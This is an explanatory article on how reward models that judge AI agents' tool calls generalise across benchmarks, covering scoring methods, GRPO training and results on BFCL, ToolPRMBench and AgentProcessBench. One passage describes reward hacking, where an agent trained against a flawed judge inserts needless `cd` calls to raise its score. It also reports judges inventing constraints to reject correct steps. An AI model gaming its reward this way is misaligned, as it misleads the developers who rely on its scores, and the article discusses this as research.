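# How well reward models for tool use generalise across benchmarks

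## What is a reward model for tool use, and what can change between training and use?

A reward model for tool use is a machine-learning model that scores or compares actions an agent has taken or proposes to take. An agent is a language model that can run outside functions (a file-system command, a database query, a flight search), read the results and decide what to do next. The reward model does not run these functions itself. Developers use its judgements to choose between candidate actions, sort training data or train the agent further.

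Developers train a reward model on examples that involve particular tools and tasks, then want to use it with others, because labelled examples are expensive and new tools keep appearing. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on generalisation, which means that it judges correctly on benchmarks and environments it wasn't trained on as well as on those it was.

### Tool calls and trajectories

A tool call is a structured request to run one function, with the function's name and arguments. Agents usually write it in JSON, a plain-text data format. For example, `{"name": "cd", "arguments": {"folder": "document"}}` is a call to move into the folder "document" in a simulated file system. The developer supplies a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description of what the tool does and which arguments it takes.

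A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the results the environment returns. In a short example reproduced in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a user wants a report moved into a new folder called "temp". The agent calls `cd` to enter the right directory, and the environment returns the current directory. The agent then calls `mkdir` to create the folder, which returns an empty result, and `mv` to move the file, which returns a confirmation.

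A case study by Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *ToolPRMBench*, a benchmark for reward models that judge single steps, shows how an agent can go wrong. A user asks an agent to find all files with "test" in their names, which it does with the `find` tool. The user then asks it to put the images and text files in a directory called "backup_tests". In this environment, the copy tool `cp` accepts only names in the current directory, for both source and destination, so the agent has to call `cd` before copying. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) reproduces the error message an agent gets if it doesn't, "path not allowed in destination". Ordinary Unix `cp` accepts paths, so the mistake is easy to make and easy for a judge to miss.

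### Scoring the outcome or scoring the step

An outcome reward model scores a finished output, such as a complete set of tool calls. In the copying example, it would receive the user's requests, the tool descriptions and the whole list of calls, and return one judgement. A good one would rank `find`, `cd`, `cp` with bare names above `find`, `cp` with paths. A process reward model scores each step of a trajectory. It would receive the history up to the second request and a candidate for the next action, and should rate `cd` above `cp` with paths. This is difficult because `cd` copies nothing, so a model that scores actions by their resemblance to the request will pick the wrong one.

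Li, Yao and colleagues write the situation down as follows. The user's instruction is $x$, the agent's action at step $t$ is $a_t$, and the environment's result is $o_t$. The history before step $t$ is then

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

A test case consists of this history, the descriptions of the available tools, a correct action $a_t^+$, and an incorrect action $a_t^-$. The two actions form a preference pair, meaning two candidates for the same situation, one of which is labelled better than the other.

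The two kinds of model can score the same trajectory differently without either being wrong. Suppose the agent calls `cp` with a path, gets an error message, calls `cd` and then copies the files properly. A model that scores outcomes has little reason to mark the run down, because the files end up where the user wanted them, but a model that scores steps should mark down the failed call. People who evaluate agents have started to record both failed calls and final outcomes. *Prefix Executability* (2026) logs the first call that fails in each run and, separately, whether the run eventually succeeds.

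The choice between outcome and step-level reward models depends partly on cost. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) chose outcome models for *ToolRM*, an IBM Research project, on the grounds that step-level labels are expensive and outcome models often do nearly as well. However, *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which human annotators labelled the individual steps of tool-using agents, reports that adding step-level signals to outcome signals improved the choice among several candidate trajectories. The distinction is also less clear in practice. Nearly half of IBM's training examples come from multi-turn conversations, where the model receives the conversation so far and scores the next tool call, which is very close in form to scoring a step.

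### Turning preferences into scores

A discriminative reward model outputs a number. To build one, Agarwal and colleagues took an ordinary language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a layer that produces a single score. The training data are preference pairs, so nobody has to decide that a given call deserves a 7 or a 0.4. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output $y$ the score $r(x,y)$ for input $x$, the probability that $y_+$ is the better of two outputs is

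$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the `cd` action a score of 1.2 and the faulty `cp` action 0.2. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so the probability is 3.32 / 4.54, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. Here that loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.31 and the correction would be larger.

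The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards zero. But training still mainly compares answers to the same input, so a score of 1.2 on one task may not mean the same as 1.2 on another.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. The main example for tool use comes from *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which calls its models ToolRM, the same name IBM uses for its own. The model receives a conversation and two candidate responses, assesses each response, and names the better one. A developer can read the reasoning, which helps somewhat when a verdict looks odd. But writing a verdict takes far more computation than producing a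 single number. The full model's outputs averaged about 1,200 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Whether a reward model writes out its judgement or outputs a number doesn't determine whether it sees one answer or two. IBM's discriminative model scores each answer alone, and the scores are compared afterwards. A generative model can also grade a single answer. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained one to do this, using scores from a fixed rule as the target. The model learned to reproduce the spread of scores in the training set and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they switched to comparisons. The paper's main text gives no figures for these preliminary experiments.

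Comparing answers introduces position bias, where the model favours whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of content. Li, Tu and colleagues swap the order in half of their training examples. When testing, they show every pair in both orders and count a success only if the model is right both times. Under that rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25% and one that always picks the first answer scores zero, whereas both would score about 50% if each pair were shown once in random order. Accuracies from tests with different rules are not comparable without correcting for this difference.

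### Two ways to train a judge

A generative judge that must pick one of two actions can be trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce given target outputs. In the simplest version, which Li, Yao and colleagues call ToolPRM-Base, the target is the position of the correct action, 1 or 2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that position. If the probability is 0.6, the loss is 0.51; at 0.9 it is 0.11. A second version, ToolPRM-CoT, trains on a rationale of two to six sentences, written by the larger model GPT-5-mini, followed by the verdict. Because the verdict takes up only a few tokens at the end, this version is trained mostly to reproduce the larger model's wording.

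Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. It needs to know which action is correct, but it needs no model rationale. For the judge it works like this:

1. The judge receives one preference pair, in random order, and writes several verdicts with reasoning. Li, Yao and colleagues sample eight.
2. A program gives each verdict a reward of 1 if it names the correct action and 0 if it does not.
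3. The program subtracts the average reward of the group from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the verdict's advantage.
4. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in verdicts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A limit on how far each probability counts as having moved keeps the update small.

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$. Each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.43, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.43, about −1.73. *SEAL* (2026), which is about training agents and not judges, derives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the right ones get $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and the wrong ones get $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For groups of eight this gives:

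| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each right verdict | Advantage of each wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

(Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which shrinks all these values by about 6%, to +0.54 and −1.62 in the case of six.)

The last row matters because when all eight verdicts are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the pair provides no learning signal. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a pair will produce eight right verdicts in about two groups out of three, so easy examples soon stop contributing. Some versions of GRPO add a KL penalty, which holds the model close to where it started and can still move it a little when the rewards all agree. Li, Yao and colleagues keep a small KL penalty, while Li, Tu and colleagues leave it out.

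The reward also does not depend on the judge's reasoning. *SEAL* shows algebraically that all right answers in a group get one advantage and all wrong answers get another, whatever the mistake. With only two options, a guess is right half the time, and GRPO reinforces a lucky verdict as much as a well-argued one. However, the reward does not require the judge to match a teacher's phrasing, which is one reason to hope that the judge's verdicts carry over better to unfamiliar tools.

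The details of the reward rule can also matter. Li, Yao and colleagues describe theirs as checking that the correct label appears in the text after the reasoning. Taken literally, this rule would reward a response that names both actions. Li, Tu and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the program can extract one valid choice.

### What the judgements are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, where the agent produces n candidate outputs and the reward model picks the one to keep. If an agent gets a task right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight attempts will be right about 94% of the time. A perfect reward model would therefore raise the agent's success rate from 30% to about 94%, one that picks at random would leave it at 30%, and one that ranks plausible mistakes above correct outputs would lower it. Picking from eight outputs takes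 eight scores with a model that scores each output separately, and at least seven comparisons with a model that compares two at a time.

A reward model can also be used to filter training data. Agarwal and colleagues score examples with their reward model, keep the better ones and fine-tune an agent on those. Here the reward model's mistakes do harm later, by affecting what the agent learns.

The third use is training the agent by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as the reward. This is separate from using reinforcement learning to train the reward model, though GRPO can be used for both. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *ToolRM*, the published version of the Qwen team's work, that their model can support training the agent this way. This use is the most demanding because the agent adapts to the reward model over many rounds.

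### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on generalisation comes from four agent benchmarks: BFCL, ToolSandbox, GTA and ToolTalk. Researchers have turned these into tests for reward models by collecting right and wrong actions from them. Li, Yao and colleagues train on parts of BFCL and ToolSandbox and keep GTA and ToolTalk for testing.

The best-known benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe tests of single and parallel function calls in several programming languages, which a program checks by parsing the structure of each call. Other tests check whether a model refrains from making a call when it should, and whether it can work through several steps in a changing environment. *Critical-State RL* (2026) explains that some multi-turn tasks withhold a necessary tool until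 a later turn and others withhold a necessary argument, so the model should wait or look something up before making the call. BFCL has also grown from version to version, so two results on it may come from rather different tests. Agarwal and colleagues count over 4,400 test cases in the edition they used, and *ISE* (2026) counts 5,217 in version 4.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024), from Apple, provides an environment whose tools change a shared state and depend on one another in ways the user does not spell out. A simulated user responds to what the agent does. The benchmark scores each trajectory against intermediate and final milestones that a successful one must pass.

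GTA (Jize Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for general-purpose tool agents. ToolTalk (Nicholas Farn and Richard Shin, 2023) tests tool use in conversation.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model was trained on and those it is later used on. Researchers usually test for it with a held-out benchmark, one that supplied no training examples, which papers often call out-of-distribution or out-of-domain. These labels depend on the training data used in each study. Agarwal and colleagues test on ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated tool-use tasks, while Li, Tu and colleagues use it as a source of training data. The labels are also vague, because a change of benchmark usually changes several things at once, and a reward model may handle some of those changes and fail on others.

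The most visible change is in the tools and their schemas. New function names and arguments bring new format conventions. *Of Errors and Echoes* gives an example where a model enters a pickup time as "10:00 AM", the format of another reservation tool in the list, when the right tool expects "10:00". A judge has to read the schema to catch that error, and one that has instead memorised which calls tend to be right will do worse on new tools. Memorisation is also a problem for the models that supply the wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues drew their tasks from public datasets that many language models have trained on, and replaced the function and parameter names with random strings so that the models generating the calls would make their typical mistakes instead of reciting answers they had already seen.

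The environment can change even when the tool names stay the same. Passing a path to `cp` is an error in BFCL's file system but good practice in a Unix shell. A reward model that learned the rule from BFCL could penalise correct commands elsewhere, and one that learned from ordinary shell scripts would approve the faulty call in the case study. In an environment like ToolSandbox, the judge must also track state that no single tool description mentions.

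Interactions can be longer in use than in training. Li, Tu and colleagues train on seven datasets, which average between 3 and almost 12 turns per conversation, but an agent at work may continue for much longer. Whether a call is right may then depend on information from many steps earlier, such as which directory the agent is in.

The agent making the errors may change between training and use. Weak models get function names wrong or garble the format, while strong models make fewer mistakes that are harder to see. A reward model that has learned to recognise obvious mistakes can therefore look accurate until it is paired with a better agent. IBM's training errors came from 11 open models with at most 32 billion parameters. For a test set based on BFCL, Agarwal and colleagues gathered errors from 25 models. Li, Tu and colleagues found these too easy for strong reward models to spot and collected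 new ones from seven of the best function-calling models.

The way labels are made can also change, so that the same action counts as right in one dataset and wrong in another. Agarwal and colleagues treat any call that deviates from a reference answer as an error, while Li, Tu and colleagues give partial credit. If the reference call copies a file to "backup" and the candidate copies it to "archive", one of two arguments matches and the score is 0.5. This wrong answer can then serve as the preferred one in a pair with a worse answer. Their rule gives zero to any response with the wrong number of calls, so an agent that adds a harmless `ls` to list the files before copying them would score zero. In the BFCL multi-turn setup that *Critical-State RL* describes, however, read-only queries carry no penalty. Human annotators may want a neutral label for steps that are neither right nor wrong,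 and *AgentProcessBench* includes one.

The wrong actions also come from different procedures. Li, Yao and colleagues use three. In offline sampling, a model follows a correct trajectory up to some step and then proposes its own next action, which becomes the rejected one if it differs from the reference. In online sampling, the agent runs freely, and another language model finds the first wrong step in each failed run and writes a correction. In error injection, a language model inserts a deliberate mistake into a correct trajectory. Each procedure may leave traces unrelated to correctness. For example, in online sampling one model writes the good action and another writes the bad one, so a judge could learn to distinguish the two models' outputs.

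Finally, the agent may be optimised against the reward model, in which case, unlike in the others, the reward model itself helps to produce the new examples. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to any file operation that follows a `cd`. This does no harm on ordinary trajectories, but an agent trained against that judge may start to call `cd` before everything, needed or not, and its scores will rise while its work stays the same or gets worse. This is reward hacking, raising the reward model's score without doing the task better. (Li, Tu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for their first judge's imitation of the training scores.) Best-of-n carries a milder form of the risk, because choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those that the judge overrates. A fixed set of preference pairs cannot contain the outputs that an agent would only learn to produce by training against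 the reward model being tested.

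## Can reward models built for other tasks recognise a wrong tool call?

Scoring tool calls without having trained on any is the largest shift a judge can face. Using such a judge is also the cheapest option for a developer, because general reward models and large language models already exist. These judges catch many of the mistakes that weak agents make, but do much worse on strong agents' mistakes and on multi-turn tasks. Which kind of judge transfers best is less clear, partly because researchers have scored them by different rules.

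### Single calls with mostly simple errors

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench, a set of 1,500 preference pairs, to test reward models on tool calls. Each pair contains a correct call and a wrong call for the same user request and list of available tools. The requests, tools and correct calls come from the single-turn parts of BFCL version 3. To get the wrong calls, the team prompted 25 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, kept the outputs that did not match the reference answer, and randomly chose one per request. In one pair, the wrong call sets `player_count` to 5 when the user asked for 6.

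| Error in the wrong call | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter value | 650 | 43% |
| Wrong function name | 403 | 27% |
| Wrong number of function calls | 245 | 16% |
| Missing optional parameter | 78 | 5% |
| Missing required parameter | 45 | 3% |
| Wrong parameter type | 43 | 3% |
| Unexpected parameter | 21 | 1% |
| Wrong output format | 15 | 1% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe most of these errors as subtle. They point to wrong values, missing optional parameters and wrong numbers of calls, which together make up 65% of the pairs. To catch the `player_count` error, for instance, a judge has to check the value against the request, because 5 is a valid number of players under the tool's schema.

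However, 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls come from one model with 0.5 billion parameters, which the team ran in two modes. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the pool, produced only 64. The sampling makes this imbalance likely, because when only the weakest model fails on a request, the wrong call has to come from that model. The imbalance supports the complaint by Li, Tu and colleagues that the benchmark is too easy for strong reward models.

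Agarwal and colleagues tested whether eight existing reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, could recognise wrong tool calls. They chose models that score well on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. They also tested six large language models as judges, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-120b. All six language models scored above 80%. Most of the reward models scored lower, and their scores varied widely, so a high score on RewardBench did not guarantee a good score on tool calls.

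Random guessing would score 50% for both groups in this test. A reward model succeeds if it gives the correct call the higher score, while a language model sees each pair once, in random order. The language models' lead does not show that writing a verdict is a better design than producing a score, because the two groups differ in other ways. The language models are mostly much larger, and their prompt included a checklist telling them to verify that each tool exists, that the parameters fit the request and that no calls are unnecessary. The reward models had learned their preferences from ordinary text.

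### Harder errors and several turns

Li, Tu and colleagues built TRBench-BFCL to make the test harder. It has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks and covers 20 types of error. The wrong answers come from seven models that are good at function calling, including GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The benchmark also includes multi-turn tasks. BFCL grades these by checking the state of the environment and the results the calls return, which can show that a turn went wrong without showing which call caused it. Li, Tu and colleagues therefore compare whole turns, so each candidate is the full list of calls the agent made in response to one user message. In the file-copying example from the previous section, one candidate would be `cd` followed by `cp` with bare file names, and the other would be `cp` with paths.

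Claude 4 Sonnet did best of the ten large language models tested, judging 64.2% of the pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, OpenAI o3 59.4% and GPT-4o 59.0%. None of the ten had trained on the team's preference data. RRM-32B, a general reward model from Microsoft Research that reasons before it answers, did about as well as Claude 4 Sonnet, with 64.5%, despite being much smaller.

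These are weighted averages, in which every pair counts equally. They depend heavily on two of the benchmark's nine parts. The reported percentages imply that 1,283 pairs come from a part called "live multiple", in which the agent has to choose among several functions to answer a request contributed by a real user. Another 495 are multi-turn pairs. Together these make up 60% of the benchmark, and they are where the judges struggle:

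| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel calls | 301 | 91.4% | 85.7% |
| Parallel calls, several functions offered | 390 | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| Live multiple | 1,283 | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| Multi-turn | 495 | 41.0% | 41.2% |

If each of the nine parts counts equally instead, Claude 4 Sonnet's average rises to 74.0%. Both averages are valid, but a developer should look at the score on the part that resembles the intended use, because a judge that can check a batch of parallel calls may still be a poor choice for an agent that works through a conversation.

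### Two scoring rules in one table

InternLM2-7B-Reward, a discriminative model with 7 billion parameters, scored highest among the general reward models at 71.2%, seven points above Claude 4 Sonnet. Li, Tu and colleagues suggest this may be because it was trained on 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, code and mathematics.

They also compare two models that Skywork, an AI company, trained on similar preference data. Skywork-Reward, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.2%, while Skywork-Critic, a generative model with 70 billion, scored 60.3%. They cautiously infer that discriminative models may generalise better to tool use than generative ones when neither has been trained specifically for it.

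The scoring rule undermines this inference. A generative judge has to be right in both orders, so it would score only 25% by guessing. A discriminative model scores each candidate alone, so order doesn't matter and it would score 50% by guessing. The two kinds of model appear in the same column of results, but a score of 60% is 35 points above chance for a generative judge and only 10 points above chance for a discriminative model.

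It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which a generative judge is right in both orders, and $b$ the share on which it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the judge saw each pair once, in random order, its expected accuracy would be

$$a = s + \frac{b}{2}.$$

The share of split verdicts $b$ can be anywhere from 0 to $1-s$, so the accuracy $a$ is between $s$ and $(1+s)/2$. For Claude 4 Sonnet, this range is 64.2% to 82.1%, which includes InternLM2-7B-Reward's 71.2%.

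Suppose a judge always picks the right answer on a share $k$ of the pairs and picks at random each time on the rest. Its score under the strict rule is then $k + (1-k)/4$. Claude 4 Sonnet's 64.2% gives $k \approx 0.52$, so its accuracy with a single order would be $k + (1-k)/2$, or about 76%, which is within the range. The table applies the same calculation to other judges.

| Judge | Output | Reported score | Possible accuracy with one order | Accuracy if it guesses when unsure |
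|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | Verdict | 64.5% | 64.5–82.3% | 76.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Verdict | 64.2% | 64.2–82.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Verdict | 61.5% | 61.5–80.7% | 74.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Verdict | 60.3% | 60.3–80.2% | 73.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | Verdict | 59.4% | 59.4–79.7% | 72.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Number | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Number | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |

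Under the guessing assumption, the ranking reverses. Even the weakest of the ten large language models would rise from its reported 57.9% to 72.0% and overtake InternLM2-7B-Reward. But the assumption may be false. A judge that misreads a schema will probably prefer the same wrong call in both orders, so the second comparison would not lower its score. If all failures were of this kind, the reported ranking would stay the same.

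The answer depends on how often each judge contradicted itself. Claude 4 Sonnet would match InternLM2-7B-Reward if about 39% of its failures were split verdicts, and o3 would match it at about 58%. If a judge guessed at random, two thirds of its failures would be split verdicts. The reported totals therefore don't establish that either kind of model transfers better, or that one of the two Skywork models transfers better than the other.

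The multi-turn results change in the same way. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 61.2% on these pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 41.0%. If each pair were shown in only one order, Claude's accuracy could be anywhere from 41.0% to 70.5%. The guessing assumption puts it at 60.7%, almost equal to InternLM2's score. On live multiple, the same assumption puts Claude ahead, at 70.0% against 65.2%.

The strict rule is still useful because a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the candidates is unreliable. A developer who checks both orders has to generate two long outputs and decide what to do when they disagree. A discriminative model avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to use one, but doesn't show that it is better at judging unfamiliar tool calls.

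FC-RewardBench offers a partial check because every model on it would score 50% by guessing. The large language models outscore most of the discriminative ones, the opposite of what Li, Tu and colleagues infer. But the models differ in size, so this evidence is also weak. A fair test would compare generative and discriminative models of the same size, with the same training data and the same chance of success by guessing.

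All the TRBench-BFCL scores above come from the 2025 version of the work. The published 2026 version reports a larger maximum gain from training on tool data, 17.94% instead of 14.28%.

### Judging every step

Choosing between two calls can be easier than judging one, because the difference between them shows the judge where to look. *AgentProcessBench* gives the judge one whole trajectory with no alternative to compare it to. The judge has to label each of the agent's steps as correct (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong (−1).

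The benchmark contains 1,000 trajectories from five models attempting the same 200 tasks. A quarter of the tasks come from BFCL and a quarter from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The rest come from GAIA and HotpotQA, where the agent has to find information with search tools. In one trajectory, the agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. A judge that only checks whether calls are well formed would miss this error, because the error is a call the agent didn't make.

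Human experts labelled all 8,509 steps. When the agent made a mistake, the experts also counted as wrong any later steps that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767.

The experts could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. To check this, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. Trained people therefore disagree on perhaps 11% to 16% of steps, so a judge should not be expected to match the labels on every step.

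The benchmark evaluation tested 20 language models as judges on two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the judge labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge correctly locates the first mistake or correctly finds none.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
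| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

These step accuracies look better than they are because most steps are correct. The benchmark's published statistics imply that a judge that labelled every step +1 would score roughly 63%, and eight of the eleven Qwen and Llama models score lower. On the BFCL trajectories, where agents make fewer mistakes, this baseline rises to about 77%. Only Kimi K2.5 with thinking and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash beat it, out of 20 judges. GPT-5.2 with thinking scores 64.9% there. A judge that scores below the baseline may still be useful, since it can catch some errors and the baseline catches none, but step accuracy alone does not show this.

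As judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B both give +1 too often, including to steps that the experts marked as wrong. This bias towards approval is stronger in the Qwen model and is the main reason for its lower accuracy. Approving wrong tool calls is a serious fault because some actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are hard to undo.

Both models are less accurate on neutral steps than on correct or wrong ones, and they often label neutral steps as correct too. It may not be clear whether an exploratory search was useful until the agent uses the result or ignores it. But neutral steps make up only about 5% of the total, so misjudging all of them would lower a judge's accuracy by about five points. Most of the lost accuracy comes from steps that the experts considered correct or wrong.

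Judges also sometimes reject a correct step because they read too much into a rule or invent a constraint that the task doesn't contain. More reasoning doesn't reliably make them more accurate. It raised the step accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 57.1% to 63.2%, but GPT-5.2-Chat beat the thinking version of GPT-5.2 on both BFCL and τ²-Bench. The developers suggest that tuning for dialogue may help the chat model follow multi-turn conversations.

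All the judges did worse on long trajectories. On the longest quarter of the trajectories in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. The judges therefore lost the most accuracy in finding where a run first went wrong, which a developer needs to know to correct the agent at the right point.

All 20 judges are general language models working from a prompt. Training a model to judge steps in another field does not seem to solve the problem, since process reward models for mathematics and web tasks average only 49–53% on ToolPRMBench.

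Most of the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, though the newest in *AgentProcessBench*, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, came out around the start of 2026. The judges' scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, since newer models in the same tests sometimes beat older ones twice their size. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 finds the first error in 44.4% of trajectories, against 40.7% for the older Qwen3-8B. The bias towards approval may be more persistent, since even the highest-scoring judge shows it.

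## Does training on two tool benchmarks carry over to two others?

Training a judge on tool calls could fix these weaknesses if what it learns also applies to tools it hasn't seen. Li, Yao and colleagues tested this with ToolPRMBench. They trained small reward models on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, then tested them on those benchmarks and two others, GTA and ToolTalk. The model they trained with reinforcement learning did much better on GTA than the untrained model it started from, and slightly better on ToolTalk. Two models that had only supervised fine-tuning did worse overall than the untrained model.

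The gain on GTA is too large to explain by a lucky choice of test pairs. The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline percentages, because the test sets are small, each method has only one training run, and the held-out pairs probably differ from the training pairs in more than their tools.

### Building the pairs

Each ToolPRMBench test is a choice between two actions, so guessing scores 50%. The hard part of building such a benchmark is finding wrong actions that an agent might really take. Li, Yao and colleagues collected them in two ways.

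In offline sampling, a language model proposes the next action after a correct history, which isolates a single decision. However, an action that differs from the reference can be just as good. If a user wants two files copied, the agent can copy either one first, but a simple comparison with the reference would count one of these orders as a mistake.

In online sampling, the agent attempts the whole task, so the history is its own, as it would be in use. The language model that annotates failed runs, by correcting the first mistake in each, gets a good deal of help:

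- For ToolSandbox, it receives the milestones, the order in which the agent must reach them, and the raw feedback from the tools. It counts a step as wrong if the agent picks the wrong tool or parameters, gives the user an incorrect response, or skips a milestone or reaches it out of order.
- For BFCL, it receives the reference answer, the results of the agent's calls, any error, and a record of whether the run passed.

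Three language models then checked the pairs to remove labelling errors. The outcome of this check agreed with human judgement on 96 of 100 sampled pairs, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 90% to 98%. This figure covers the whole benchmark, so it is weak evidence about agreement on any single part.

The finished benchmark has 987 pairs:

| | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA | ToolTalk | All four |
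|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 243 | 299 | 0 | 0 | 542 |
| Test pairs | 111 | 130 | 118 | 86 | 445 |

Only the 204 pairs from GTA and ToolTalk test whether training carries over to other benchmarks. The other test pairs come from BFCL and ToolSandbox, the benchmarks used for training, and those from BFCL may closely resemble the training pairs. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a study of how BFCL grades agents, found that its four multi-turn categories share the same 200 conversations. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which trains agents on BFCL, therefore keeps all four variants of a task on the same side of its split. If the variants were separated, a judge could be tested on almost the same situations it was trained on.

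### Three versions of one small model

All three trained models start from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. ToolPRM-Base learned only from correct verdicts, ToolPRM-CoT learned from correct verdicts and GPT-5-mini's rationales, and ToolPRM-GRPO learned from rewards for its own verdicts.

The supervised training was short, with Base and CoT each going through the 542 pairs twice. With four pairs on each of eight GPUs, Base received at most about 34 updates, while CoT's smaller batches allowed up to about 136. The GRPO version started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and went through the pairs once more. The extra training, and not only reinforcement learning, could therefore explain its better results.

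The prompts also differ. Li, Yao and colleagues asked general language models for a rationale and a choice, but asked Base and GRPO to name only the chosen action as the final answer. The comparison with untrained Qwen3-4B therefore includes a change of prompt.

The table gives the scores of these models and of three commercial models available through paid APIs. The average counts each benchmark equally.

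| Model | GTA (held out) | ToolTalk (held out) | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
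| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |

These scores come from the January 2026 version. The final version appeared in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

### The headline figures

Li, Yao and colleagues report that performance on the held-out benchmarks fell by 20.4% for Base and 13.6% for CoT, and rose by 21.8% for GRPO. These are relative changes in the average of the GTA and ToolTalk scores. The untrained model averages (63.5 + 66.2) / 2 = 64.85%, and GRPO averages 79.0%, so the change is

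$$\frac{79.0 - 64.85}{64.85} \approx +21.8\%.$$

The same calculation reproduces the other two figures:

| Model | Average on GTA and ToolTalk | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.85% | | |
| ToolPRM-Base | 51.6% | −13.25 | −20.4% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 56.0% | −8.85 | −13.6% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 79.0% | +14.15 | +21.8% |

A judge that guessed at random would show a relative change of −22.9%. Averaged over the held-out benchmarks, Base has therefore lost nearly all of the untrained model's ability. But Base does about as well as the untrained model on ToolTalk and worse than guessing on GTA.

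The untrained model starts much lower on BFCL and ToolSandbox, averaging only 34%, so large relative gains are easy to achieve on these two benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50%, a relative improvement of 47%.

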